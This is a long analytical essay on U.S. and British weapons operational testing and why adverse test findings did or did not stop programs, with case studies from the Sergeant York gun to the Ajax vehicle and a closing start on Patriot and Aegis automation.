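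Congress learned little about these failures. In one durability test, the gun was supposed to fire 15,000 rounds and travel 4,000 miles. GAO told the Senate in 1984 that the gun had fired about 3,600 rounds and travelled less than 300 miles. The Army's data sheet for Congress noted only that testers had conducted fewer events than planned.

By then the Pentagon's acquisition chief had told the Army not to order the third batch until it had solid results. A five-day trial in July 1984 did not produce them. The target was a drone helicopter fitted with radar reflectors, and Washington Monthly reported that the gun could not find it until testers raised the number of reflectors from one to four. Army officers said the reflectors made a small drone look like a larger Soviet helicopter. A Pentagon radar expert told the magazine that the testers had used many times more amplification than they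 needed to imitate the larger helicopter.

That autumn, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger suspended further production and waited for a longer test, which cost $54 million according to Time. Congress would release more production money only if Weinberger certified that the gun met its contract specifications.

In the new tests, developmental testers checked the gun against its specifications from December 1984 to May 1985, and soldiers used it in 30-minute mock battles from April to June 1985. The Army compared how many friendly forces survived air attack when defended by Sergeant Yorks and when defended by older Vulcan guns. To pass, the Sergeant York had to cut losses by 27 to 36 percent compared with the Vulcan.

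| Measure | Required | Result in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract specifications met | 163 | 141 |
| Hours between failures, power and gun-moving system | 260 | 36 |
| Hours between failures, whole gun | 37 | 21 |
| Share of time ready for use | 90% | 64% at best, or about 33% counting supply and administrative delays |
| Average time to repair | 0.5 to 1 hour | 2 hours |

Whether the Sergeant York gun had passed the mock battles was harder to say. Only 51 trials were valid, and their conditions varied a good deal. The Army centre that ran the test therefore gave more weight to the gun's individual chances to engage an aircraft, of which there were more than 1,200, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. Chances within the same trial were not independent, since they shared the same crews, terrain and weather. The Army's service test agency excluded trials in which the aircraft had posed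 no threat, and decided that the gun met the criteria. The office of the Secretary of the Army then called it significantly better than the Vulcan, without mentioning the weaknesses in the criteria that both earlier evaluations had acknowledged. The Pentagon told GAO that the later evaluators had more complete data.

The new test office reviewed the same results and found the gun neither effective nor suitable. Weinberger accepted this finding over the Army's and cancelled the program on 27 August 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns.

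The Army had a reasonable complaint about the test. Its gun could reach about four kilometres, but the Pentagon let the pilots playing the enemy hover up to six kilometres away. James Ambrose, the Army's under secretary, told Stars and Stripes (1985) that Soviet pilots would rarely hit anything from that distance in a real battle, especially in Europe's hills and bad weather. Ambrose had earlier overseen the gun's development as a vice president of Ford Aerospace, so he was hardly neutral, but his objection deserves an answer on its merits. The gun had failed against a threat it wasn't designed for, but soldiers would have had to face whichever threat appeared, and the helicopters' distance doesn't explain why the gun was so often under repair.

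Army leaders also told Weinberger that stopping made little financial sense because another $200 million would complete a force of 263 guns. The Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986) found that ending the contracts would probably cost about as much. On those figures, buying the remaining guns would have cost little more than canceling them. But the Army would also have had to train crews and buy spare parts for years, and if only a third of the guns were ready at any time, it would have had about 87 working ones.

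*DIVAD gun gets the axe* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1985) reported that Defense Secretary Weinberger said the gun offered only "marginal improvements" that were not worth the extra cost, and that canceling it would save $3 billion. The same newspaper's editorial, *Scrapping the York gun*, noted that he also had to trim weapons spending to fit a flat budget. So when Weinberger received the test result, he needed savings and had already stopped ordering guns. He also had an evaluation from outside the Army. Without it, he would have had to choose among the Army's own conflicting evaluations.

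The best-known story about the Sergeant York is that its radar mistook a latrine fan for a helicopter. The trade publication *Defense Week* reported the incident, and *Washington Monthly* added that Ford officials had phoned the reporter to ask him to write "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead. If they made that call, something like the incident probably happened. But Adam (1987), in *The Sergeant York gun*, warned that the published stories were not all necessarily true, citing the fan and a 1982 demonstration at which the gun reportedly swung towards the reviewing stands. GAO's detailed history of the tests mentions neither. The fan story is at least technically plausible, because the radar detected motion and a fan has spinning blades. Officials familiar with the results told *Stars and Stripes* about a more serious version of the problem, saying that the software never became able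 to distinguish low-flying targets, especially hovering helicopters, from trees, rocks and hills.

### The Bradley fighting vehicle

The Bradley carries infantry into battle and supports them with a cannon and anti-tank missiles. The Army wanted it to have better armour and more firepower than its older troop carrier, the M113. According to GAO's *National Defense* (1980), the Bradley exceeded its reliability goal but fell short of the Army's requirement for ballistic protection in early vulnerability tests.

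Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer who worked for the Secretary of Defense, wanted to know what would happen to the soldiers inside a Bradley armored vehicle when an enemy weapon hit it. He proposed firing at complete Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in combat. The Army preferred to start with more controlled shots and use computer models to estimate the rest.

There is a good case for the Army's method. Engineers may learn little about which part failed when a loaded vehicle burns to the ground, and each such shot destroys an expensive vehicle. They can also model many more combinations of weapon and angle than anyone could afford to test. But a model can miss effects its designers never thought of, such as how fuel, ammunition and flying metal interact inside a crowded vehicle. Burton wanted full tests mainly to find these effects.

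The Army also based part of its defense of the vehicle on how it would be used. At a House hearing in January 1986, its witnesses included the vice chief of staff, General Maxwell Thurman, the head of the Infantry School, and a sergeant from an infantry battalion in Texas. *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023), a reposted digest of the hearing, records that they discussed the Bradley's use and capabilities as well as its vulnerability. The Army seems to have wanted Congress to judge the vehicle as part of a fighting force, since good tactics and long-range missiles can keep some enemies from hitting it. That is a fair point about the overall risk to a crew, but it does not address what happens after a hit.

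In his 1993 memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*, Burton says the Air Force ordered him to Alaska in 1984, then backed down after members of Congress and reporters asked questions. He says it ordered him to Ohio in 1986, and he retired instead. The Air Force moves officers often, so a transfer alone would prove little, but these orders came while he was fighting over the tests.

By then GAO had examined the first phase of live-fire tests. In *Concerns About the Army's Vulnerability Testing*, it concluded that the Army had not given a realistic picture of the Bradley's vulnerability, partly because the test conditions made the vehicle look less vulnerable than it was. The Army's report also gave no figures for expected casualties or for how often a hit would destroy the vehicle completely. According to a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle*, GAO had reported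 that the Army avoided shots that might directly penetrate the stored ammunition. Those shots would have done much to settle the argument with Burton.

The Army began a second phase of Bradley tests in March 1986 but suspended it during a disagreement with the Pentagon, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986). That year Congress passed the law that requires live-fire tests. The Army decided to store the ammunition differently because of the test results, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) lists further improvements, including armour against 30-millimetre shells, liners to protect the crew from flying debris, changes to fuel storage and the fire-extinguishing system, and a 600-horsepower engine.

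None of this stopped production of the Bradley. The Army planned to finish combat testing in 1988, after it had bought nearly all of the 6,882 vehicles. It could accept Burton's main point about vulnerability without giving up the Bradley, because engineers could add armour and liners to the existing design. The Sergeant York would have been harder to fix, because its main fault was that it did not protect the forces around it.

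A cheaper alternative may also have pushed the Army to improve the Bradley's protection. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1987) found that a new engine had made the M113A3, an improved version of the older M113 carrier, as mobile as the Bradley. If an armour package then being tested worked, the M113A3 would also match the Bradley's protection, leaving firepower as the Bradley's main advantage.

The evidence that the redesign worked was weaker than it should have been. Although Burton had won the argument about what to test, the Army still decided much of how the tests were run. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) warned that testers would fire too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons to give statistically significant results. The mock battles also would not include helicopters or a mainly armoured enemy.

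### The V-22 Osprey

The Osprey takes off and lands like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps wanted it to replace ageing helicopters and carry troops faster and farther.

The MV-22's operational evaluation lasted eight months and ended in July 2000. Marine and Air Force crews flew early production aircraft from ships, airfields and remote sites. Lieutenant Colonel Keith Sweaney led the test team, according to Boeing's *MV-22 Operational Evaluation Concludes* (2000).

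On 8 April, during the evaluation, an Osprey crashed while landing at Marana, Arizona, and killed all 19 Marines on board. It had been descending too fast at low forward speed. In this condition, called vortex ring state, a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. An Osprey has a rotor at each wingtip, so if one loses lift before the other, the aircraft can roll over. The Navy investigated and cleared the Osprey to fly again two months later, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *V-22 Osprey*.

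The Navy's service test agency judged the Osprey effective and suitable for operations from land in October 2000. It withheld judgment on operations from ships until it had checked the mechanism that folds the rotors and wing. In November it gave full approval, after the program made improvements. The test office disagreed later that month. Its account of the evaluation called the Osprey effective and praised its range, speed and payload, but did not find it suitable. The main problems were reliability, maintenance, availability and the aircraft's ability to work with other equipment. The office also wanted more tests of vortex ring state and of items that the Navy had exempted from the evaluation.

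Defense and the National Interest, a website critical of the program, counted 19 such exemptions, granted because engineers could not fix known faults in time. It also reported that in January 2001 the Pentagon's test director disclosed 177 failures of flight-critical systems.

The US Marine Corps responded that the Osprey was ready for full-rate production and pointed to 118 improvements that addressed the test office's concerns. The response had some basis, since some of the faults were specific to the aircraft as tested and the Marines believed they had since fixed them. But the test office had no evidence from operational testing that the repairs worked.

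On 11 December 2000, another Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing all four Marines on board, including Sweaney. A hydraulic line had leaked in one of the engine housings at the wingtips, and a software fault had made the aircraft harder to control when the crew tried to recover. The Marine Corps grounded its Ospreys.

In January 2001, the Marine Corps also removed the commander of its Osprey training squadron after an allegation that he had told Marines to falsify maintenance records. False records could make the aircraft appear available more often than it was, and poor availability was one of the main reasons for the test office's adverse finding. The scandal made the Marine Corps' assurances about reliability much harder to accept, although it did not show that anyone had falsified the operational test.

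The Pentagon then had the aircraft redesigned instead of cancelling it. The new version had completely redesigned nacelles and other changes to make it more reliable. In 2005 a Marine test squadron flew eight of these aircraft under a plan the test office had approved. The test office's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft* reported that the Osprey was now effective, suitable, and survivable against a medium threat. On 28 September 2005, the Pentagon's acquisition chief approved full-rate production, nearly five years after the first adverse finding.

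The effect of that finding is hard to separate from that of the crashes. The test office later wrote that the Navy had postponed its production decision "based in part" on the November 2000 report, so the finding had some influence. But the Marine Corps still pressed for full-rate production after reading the report, and the postponement could easily have been brief. The December crash and the records scandal made it much harder to go ahead with production.

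Yet the April crash had killed nearly five times as many people and grounded the aircraft for only two months. One difference was that, by December, a report had already cast doubt on the aircraft's reliability and maintenance, which made the second crash look less like an isolated accident. The report can't be credited with the grounding, because a fatal hydraulic failure would probably have caused it anyway. The report mattered more afterwards, because it gave the engineers faults to repair and the 2005 testers something to check.

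### The IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, is a version of Microsoft's HoloLens headset adapted for soldiers. It projects maps, images from night-vision sensors and other information in front of the wearer's eyes. In 2021 the Army signed a contract with Microsoft worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years.

The Army tested early versions of the IVAS headset with soldiers from the start, in events it called "soldier touchpoints". In late 2019, soldiers wore a version that Microsoft had not yet toughened for military use. During tests in 2021, soldiers reported headaches, nausea and neck strain, and could not complete essential combat tasks (Roque, *US Army soldiers experienced physical side-effects using IVAS, Pentagon report finds*). The Army postponed the full operational test that year to fix hardware problems. Janes reported that Congress had cut money for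 buying headsets, while the Army said it had fixed most of the faults or would do so before fielding.

A larger trial in May and June 2022 again produced poor results. Most of the soldiers had at least one physical symptom, such as dizziness, eyestrain or nausea. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that, of the soldiers who felt discomfort, more than 80 percent had symptoms in less than three hours. The headset's essential functions also still failed too often.

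The soldiers preferred their existing night-vision goggles and separate device for maps and messages to IVAS. According to the test office, their reasons were that IVAS was cumbersome, worked badly in low light, limited their side vision and made shooting difficult. They also had trouble telling friend from foe. Testing IVAS against specifications for screen resolution or battery life would probably not have revealed most of these problems.

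Even so, the director, Nickolas Guertin, did not call IVAS a failure. He urged the Army to improve it before fielding it more widely, according to C4ISRNET's *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022). The test office later wrote that it could not determine from the trial whether the headset was effective. The Army had marked the 79-page report restricted, but Bloomberg obtained a summary and published the findings.

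For the 2023 budget year, Congress quickly refused the Army's request for about $400 million to buy headsets and provided $40 million to develop a better one. Legislators did not need a formal verdict of "not effective" to act. The test results, which included headaches, were easy to understand, and most of the planned purchases had not yet been made.

Microsoft improved the low-light sensors for version 1.1 and redesigned the headset for version 1.2. Soldiers began testing version 1.2 in the summer of 2023, and the Army planned an operational test for early 2025. According to the test office's 2024 review, the Army later planned to begin fielding in the last three months of 2025. Instead, Microsoft handed the program to Anduril, a defense company, in 2025. That September, the Army hired Anduril and another company, Rivet, to build prototypes for a successor called Soldier Borne Mission Command.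 The Army had once expected a large fleet of Microsoft headsets, but it entered 2026 with two companies working on a replacement.

### Why these findings had an effect

Four possible explanations are a rival weapon, attention from Congress, casualties, and a test early enough to save money.

| Program | What users could use instead | What Congress did | Harm to users | Purchases when the results arrived |
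|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant York | Vulcan gun | Made production money conditional | No deaths behind the decision | 64 of 614 guns delivered |
| Bradley | M113A3 carrier | Held hearings and passed the live-fire law | Expected casualties in combat | Production well under way |
| V-22 | Older helicopters | Received the test office's report | 23 deaths in two crashes | Early production aircraft only |
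| IVAS | Existing goggles and map device | Cut purchasing money | Headaches, nausea and eyestrain | Early versions only |

Adverse test results could stop or change a weapon without casualties. Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York although it had not had a fatal accident, and the Army redesigned IVAS because it caused headaches and performed poorly. In the V-22 program, deaths probably did more than the test report to stop the aircraft, but the first crash delayed it only briefly.

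Each weapon had an alternative, but that did not always make the adverse finding easier to accept. The Vulcan gave the Sergeant York's testers something to compare it with, and soldiers could tell at once that they preferred their old goggles to IVAS. But the Marines' helicopters were so old that the Marine Corps could use their age as a reason to hurry the Osprey into service. An alternative seems to help most when troops can keep using it for a few more years.

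Early testing helped in three of the programs. Weinberger could still save most of the cost of the Sergeant York, and neither the V-22 nor IVAS had reached full-rate production. Unlike these programs, the Bradley was already being bought in large numbers. But the Bradley's faults were easier to repair on existing vehicles, so the Army could make changes without admitting that the whole purchase had been a mistake.

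Congress was involved in all four programs, but did much more in some than in others. It put conditions on money for the Sergeant York and withheld money for IVAS. For the Bradley, it gave Burton a public hearing and turned his approach into law. Its part in the V-22 decision is less clear. Outsiders could also explain the fault in each of the other three programs in a sentence: the gun did not protect the tanks, the Army had not fired at a fully loaded vehicle, and the headset made soldiers sick. Getting legislators interested in a low availability rate is much harder, which may be one reason the V-22's adverse finding had less effect before the December crash.

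These four programs cannot show which condition mattered most, because all of them were canceled or redesigned. A weapon that entered service despite a bad test might also have had a rival, worried legislators and most of its budget unspent.

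## When were weapons bought or fielded despite adverse results?

Officials can override an operational test in three ways. They can openly go ahead despite an adverse finding and give their reasons. They can buy or field the weapon before the test, so that the finding arrives when they have little left to decide. Or they can change the weapon's requirements so that the result no longer counts as a failure.

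Suppose the infantry company reports that two-thirds of the reconnaissance drone's alerts point at civilian cars. A general might field the drone anyway because the soldiers have nothing better and can check each alert with binoculars. That decision is made openly, so anyone can later ask whether it was right. If the Army has already bought 15,000 of its 20,000 drones, the finding can affect only the remaining 5,000. The Army could also rewrite the requirement so that the drone only has to watch the fences of military bases, where few civilian cars pass. The drone would then pass its test, but the infantry would still have no good way to watch a road.

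Any of these choices can be sensible, but when officials buy early or change the requirement, nobody has to explain why the fault is acceptable, so mistakes are harder to spot afterwards. A missile defense system, the F-35 fighter, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Predator drone and Britain's Ajax armoured vehicle provide examples of all three, sometimes within one program.

### A missile defense fielded before its tests

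The Pentagon built the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system to protect the United States from a few long-range missiles, such as those North Korea might launch. Its interceptors stand in silos in Alaska and California. Each carries a device that separates in space and destroys an incoming warhead by flying into it.

In August 2000, the test office made 50 recommendations for testing the missile defense system. In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to start fielding it in 2004. GAO's *Missile Defense* found that the system's developer, the Missile Defense Agency, was acting on most of the recommendations about flight tests but would not complete many of them before the planned fielding date of September 2004. For example, the test office wanted more launch sites and interception areas because the existing range restricted which flights the agency could try. The administration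 could go ahead because fielding does not have to wait for the test office's report.

Officials argued that the country had no defense against these missiles and that engineers could improve a simple one after it was installed. Their argument has merit because the only alternative to an unproven interceptor was no interceptor, whereas the Army could have kept its Vulcan guns instead of the Sergeant York. The main drawback is that a president who doesn't know how well the defense works can't know how far to rely on it in a crisis.

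Testing after fielding went slowly. According to the test office's *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)*, three years later the agency had only twice hit a realistic target with an interceptor that was launched from an operational type of silo and used data from a deployed radar. The office still had too little flight data to evaluate the system properly. The target malfunctioned in a December 2008 test, and the office described both the target and the scenario as "uncomplicated". In early 2013, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Lather, Rinse, Repeat* drew attention to the office's judgement that the defense against long-range missiles had not become more capable.

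*Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (Grego, 2014) reports that the system had hit its target in 9 of 17 attempts, or 53 percent, by the middle of 2014. The Pentagon had just announced 65 hits in 81 attempts, or 80 percent, but that figure covered all its missile defenses, including Patriot, which targets short-range missiles. Even the 53 percent is hard to interpret, because the 17 tests included prototypes and two versions of the device that hits the warhead.

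Commanders can compensate for a poor interceptor by firing several at each missile. If each has a 53 percent chance of hitting and the misses are independent, four interceptors have a 95 percent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.47⁴). But firing more helps much less if the misses come from a design fault that all four share. The agency therefore had good reason to test a salvo in flight, but a 2019 GAO report, also called *Missile Defense*, describes a decade of delays to that test.

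The test office's assessment of the system did improve. In one annual report, quoted by the blog Alert 5, the office credited the system with "a limited capability" against small numbers of simple missiles and noted that testers were still finding new ways interceptors could fail. According to CSIS's *DoD Report*, the office later judged that the system had shown it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

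Fielding also made testing harder because the interceptors in silos came from the same small stock as those used in flight tests. As the agency prepared to choose a builder for the next interceptor, the test office reported that too few existing interceptors were left for a flight test every year. It added that the computer models were not yet good enough to quantify the system's effectiveness.

### The F-35: nearly a thousand aircraft before the decision

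The F-35 stealth fighter shows how strong the incentive to start production early can be. The Pentagon approved it for full-rate production on 12 March 2024, after it had already been in production for nearly 13 years. By then, Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 990 aircraft worldwide and its factory was working near its peak rate, according to Aviation Week's *F-35 Clears Long-Delayed Full-Rate Production Milestone* (2024). Rosenberg (2024), writing for Janes, noted that the decision had slipped by nearly a decade.

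In July 2015 the Marine Corps declared its first squadron of ten F-35s ready for combat without waiting for the operational test. It had held a trial aboard the USS Wasp that May, but Michael Gilmore, then director of the test office, objected in a memo that the trial had not been an operational test and could not show that the aircraft was effective or suitable. The Marine Corps had set its own criteria for readiness and judged that the squadron met them. Gilmore and the Marine Corps could both have been right, because a service can choose criteria that an aircraft meets well before it can do everything that testers will eventually require.

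The operational test ended in September 2023, and the test office issued its classified report in February 2024. POGO obtained a copy with the overall conclusions blacked out. According to POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, the readable parts show that the F-35 met only one of its requirements for availability, reliability and maintenance. No version was available more than 62 percent of the time, even with extensive help from contractors, and the testers struggled to get four aircraft of the same version into the air together. The gun on the Air Force version could not hit its targets because of faults in its design and installation. Every test flight by that version, and 80 percent of those by the Marine version, used an aircraft that fell short of the stealth standard. The Navy version had no reported stealth shortfall.

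William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, defended his approval by calling the F-35 "stable and agile" and saying the program had dealt properly with all legal requirements, Rosenberg reported. The acting test director, Raymond O'Toole, confirmed that his office had delivered the legally required report. These statements show that the Pentagon followed procedure, but not why the faults were acceptable. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) describes full-rate production as the point at which a program has demonstrated acceptable performance and reliability. Yet in 2023 the Air Force version met two of its three reliability requirements, the Marine version met one, and the Navy version met none.

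Still, a refusal would probably have achieved little. The factory was already building aircraft at close to its highest rate under the name of low-rate production, and would presumably have continued. Congress was also poorly placed to object. POGO found that some committee members' staff had still not seen any version of the test report seven months after the decision. Because the conclusions were classified, those who had seen them could not discuss them publicly.

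The services did refuse to accept some aircraft, for a different reason. Lockheed Martin had begun building F-35s with new computers, known as Technology Refresh 3, whose software did not work properly. According to the test office's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the services took none of these aircraft for a year after the planned delivery date of July 2023. They then agreed to accept them with software that lacked combat functions older F-35s already had. In effect, the services had redefined the requirement so that aircraft built for combat could enter service for training. By the end of September 2025, they had received 158 aircraft with the new computers, none of them combat-capable, according to the test office's *F-35 Lightning II*.

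Software for the older aircraft was little better. The program had planned three trial versions of one update and needed at least 13. In fiscal year 2025, testers filed 17 fault reports on the update, many about functions that had worked before. Pilots also sometimes have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight. The maintenance database does not log these restarts automatically and pilots seldom report them, so the official figures overstate the aircraft's reliability.

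The program office has long considered such problems under control. When Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan ran the program, the office said that one test-office report held "no surprises" and that the problems were "manageable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee (2024), the program's head said that 64.2 percent of the fleet had been able to fly at least one kind of mission for several days that February. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) found that this rate had fallen from 67 percent in 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, while the share of time in which an aircraft could fly all its missions had fallen from 38 to 25 percent.

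Supporters point to the F-35's performance in war. It was flying missions over Iran in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026). One defender, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, said it had "delivered in combat like none other" when it had enough spare parts and experienced maintainers. This is decent evidence that a well-supported F-35 is effective. It is also consistent with the published findings, most of which concern whether the services can keep the whole fleet flying, and the testers have so far been right about that.

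### The Littoral Combat Ship and its shrinking tests

The Navy designed the Littoral Combat Ship as a small, fast ship for coastal waters, with a "mission package" for fighting small boats, hunting submarines or clearing mines. In a report required by Congress's defense law for 2015, the test office concluded that the Navy's plan to use the ship where it might face intense combat seemed inconsistent with its ability to survive there. Neither the submarine package nor the mine package had yet proved effective. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Littoral Combat Ship/Frigate (LCS/FF) Program* (2017) listed similar doubts about the ship's weapons and survivability, along with its rising cost.

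The Navy kept buying the ships until its orders ran out in 2025, though by then it had already begun to retire earlier ones. The USS Sioux City entered service in November 2018 and left in August 2023, although the class was designed to last about 25 years. The 2023 budget also dropped the submarine-hunting package. This may well have been right, since the package cost money and did not work. But the Navy had justified the ship partly as a submarine hunter, and nobody would now test whether it could do that job.

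The mine package has a longer history of overrides. It uses helicopters and a drone boat to find and destroy mines while the ship stays outside the minefield. In 2016 the Navy sent two of the helicopter systems, one that finds mines with a laser and one that destroys them, to the fleet without an initial operational test. Military Times (2026) quotes a public version of a test-office report from that year, which concluded that the mine-destroying system "cannot neutralize most of the mines in the Navy's threat scenarios". The Pentagon's inspector general also found that the Navy had improperly declared three of the package's systems ready for use, according to Defense Daily's *DoD IG*.

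In 2022 the test office reported that the drone boat's minesweeping gear was available only 29 percent of the time. If three ships each carried one set and the sets broke down independently, all three would be ready at once about 2 percent of the time, and none would be ready about 36 percent of the time.

The test office's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* reports that the Navy declared the package operational in March 2023, before completing its operational test. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified that the package, together with the Navy's other mine-clearing units in the Middle East, could replace the old Avenger minesweepers there. A regional commander may most need to know whether all these units together can do the job, but a favourable answer does not show that the ship contributes much. The program office has since told the test office that it does not intend to run the remaining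 tests, so the test office cannot determine whether the package is effective.

The Navy did have good reason to replace the wooden-hulled Avengers. They work in or near minefields, and the four in Bahrain had each served more than 30 years. A Navy official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the new package can deal with mines "at a safer distance". But Anthony Cowden, a retired captain, pointed out in Military Times that a new system can be officially operational even if it sweeps mines only a tenth as well as the old one.

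In March 2026, Iran reportedly began laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Two of the three mine-clearing ships based in Bahrain were then in Malaysia, some 3,000 nautical miles away, according to The Maritime Executive (2026). On 1 April, Navy Times (2026) reported that the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, had called the equipment "a very good package". Ten days later, two of the remaining Avengers were heading from Japan towards the Middle East, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Stages for Mine Clearance as Hormuz Blockade Begins* (2026).

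The regional commander told reporters that American forces had cleared the shipping lanes by late August (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes the work of divers and underwater drones. The operation succeeded, but the Navy used several kinds of equipment, so the success is weak evidence about the mine package itself.

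Mike Sparks, a retired captain who commanded one of the old minesweepers, was more hopeful about the package. He told Military Times that people had also doubted his ship and that its crew had proved them wrong, even using its equipment in Iraqi rivers, which nobody had intended. On this view, troops can sometimes get more out of a weapon than its tests suggest. The Predator drone is the best example of this.

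### The Predator: a bad verdict and a successful weapon

The Predator is a slow drone that can circle for up to 24 hours and send live video to commanders. The Air Force flew it over Bosnia from 1995, and later over Iraq and Serbia, before its operational test in October 2000. Here too, the Air Force had planned to begin full-rate production in the summer of 1999, before the test, according to the test office's *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*.

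In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan was beginning, the test office's new director, Thomas Christie, reported that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable". In the test, its infrared camera had a 5 percent probability of recognising a tank, against a goal of 90 percent. The drone also located targets inaccurately and could not take off in rain, snow, ice, fog or frost.

The next month, a CIA-operated Predator fired missiles that helped destroy an al-Qaeda leadership compound near Kabul. President Bush then asked Congress for $158 million to buy 22 more Predators and upgrade the existing ones, according to AccessWDUN (2002). Aviation Week's *Predator 'not suitable,' says Pentagon tester; DOD officials defend program* reported that Pentagon officials openly defended the program against Christie's verdict. Earlier in 2001, an Air Force test pilot had told a conference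 that the drone offered "great capability to commanders in the field", according to FlightGlobal. Officials knew about the adverse finding when they went ahead, and they could soon cite the strike in support of the program.

Experience in the field confirmed several of the faults that testers had found in the Predator, and military users had set the requirements for the drone. This makes it less likely that the testers were wrong or held it to impossible standards. One in eight of the Air Force's Predators crashed in the six months to February 2002. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* put the total losses since the program began at about 20, most of them over enemy territory. The pictures from high altitude could be so poor that crews had to fly lower, where the drone was easy to shoot down.

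Testers had compared the Predator, then an unarmed reconnaissance drone, with its written requirements. But commanders in late 2001 needed to know whether the drone, now sometimes armed, would help them more than anything else they could send that week. The Taliban had weak air defenses, and a crew that circles for hours gets many chances to identify a target. A laser-guided missile also depends less on accurate map coordinates than an artillery shell does, because it flies towards a spot of laser light. Poor target recognition was still a serious fault, and arming the drone made it more serious because a crew that misidentified people could now kill them.

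Losing a Predator was also fairly cheap. In an October 2001 Pentagon briefing published by FAS, an official called such drones "attritable", meaning that the military could accept losing some, especially if the alternative was losing an aircrew. The test office had put the price of one aircraft below $3.5 million. At that winter's crash rate, a force of 16 Predators would lose two aircraft in six months, worth up to $7 million in total, without losing any pilots.

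The finding was useful even though officials overrode it. A commander who knows the drone can't take off in frost can arrange other cover for cold mornings, and engineers who know the camera is weak can replace it. Christie seems to have seen the limits of a simple pass-or-fail verdict. In the test office's *FY 2001 Annual Report* (2002), he wanted his office to report what a system had shown it could do so far, instead of only judging it at the end. He was also looking for weapons his office already knew enough about to be confident they would help as they were.

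The decision to use the Predator was probably right, but the reasons don't apply to every weapon. The Predator was cheap, uncrewed and few in number, and commanders could stop using it if it performed poorly. Little of this is true of the F-35. Success in combat may also leave much of a weapon untested. The test office noted that the MQ-9, the Predator's larger successor, had delivered missiles and bombs effectively in combat, but that its operational test had not assessed it as a surveillance aircraft.

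### Ajax, without a statutory test office

Britain has no equivalent of the test office. Its Ministry of Defence ordered 589 Ajax armoured vehicles from General Dynamics, mainly to scout for the army. During trials, noise and vibration damaged some soldiers' hearing and caused other symptoms, and the army halted the trials in 2020 and again in 2021. A 2023 review by the barrister Clive Sheldon found that officials had not listened properly to the soldiers and government scientists who warned of the problems, and had been slow to pass bad news to their superiors.

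The ministry declared the vehicle ready for operations in November 2025. That same month, soldiers fell ill after using it on Exercise Titan Storm. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, later said officials had assured him in writing that the vehicle was safe.

The ministry published another review, led by the engineer Jonathan Simcock, on 30 November 2026. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that the review concluded the ministry had declared Ajax ready too early, and found serious failures in quality, safety and how the organisation listened to its soldiers. The review blamed optimism and poor communication, among other things, but found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers. Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, who commands the army's land forces, accepted that "we did not listen well enough". Sheldon had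 reached much the same conclusion three years earlier.

An American-style test office might not have prevented this. Gilmore could not stop the Marine Corps from declaring its F-35s ready in 2015, and a British director with the same powers could not have stopped the Ajax declaration. But Pollard would have had a written judgement from someone outside the program to compare with the assurances he received. Parliament would have had it too, instead of waiting for reviews that came after soldiers had fallen ill. Such a judgement would matter most in a case like Ajax, where a warning seems to have become weaker as it was reported upward, even though nobody set out to conceal it. As the F-35 shows, it gives legislators little help if few of them can read it.

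The ministry had meanwhile kept accepting vehicles, and had taken 227 of the 589 by September 2026, according to the Greek defense magazine article *Βρετανικό τεθωρακισμένο Ajax* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). On the day it published the Simcock review, it added £2.2 billion to the budget, which brought the cost to more than £14 million a vehicle, by the calculation in *British Army’s Ajax cost now exceeds £14m per vehicle* (Thomas, 2026). Most of the new money pays for maintenance and support. The rest is for improvements to the tracks, crew comfort and protection, which still have to pass their trials. Pollard said that evidence, not "artificial timelines", would decide what the army does with Ajax next.

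## What did tests miss in earlier automated weapons?

Testers of the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis system mostly checked whether each weapon could hit an enemy, and much less whether its crew would hold fire when they should. Long before weapons used machine learning, both systems could track a target and fire at it without an operator's command. Patriot shot down two friendly warplanes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq after its computer misclassified them. In 1988, a cruiser equipped with Aegis shot down an Iranian airliner that the system had tracked correctly but the crew had misidentified.

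### How Patriot classified a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station, where the crew watches symbols on a screen. The computer compares each object's flight path and other characteristics with criteria that programmers wrote. If the object meets the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, the crew sees the symbol for one.

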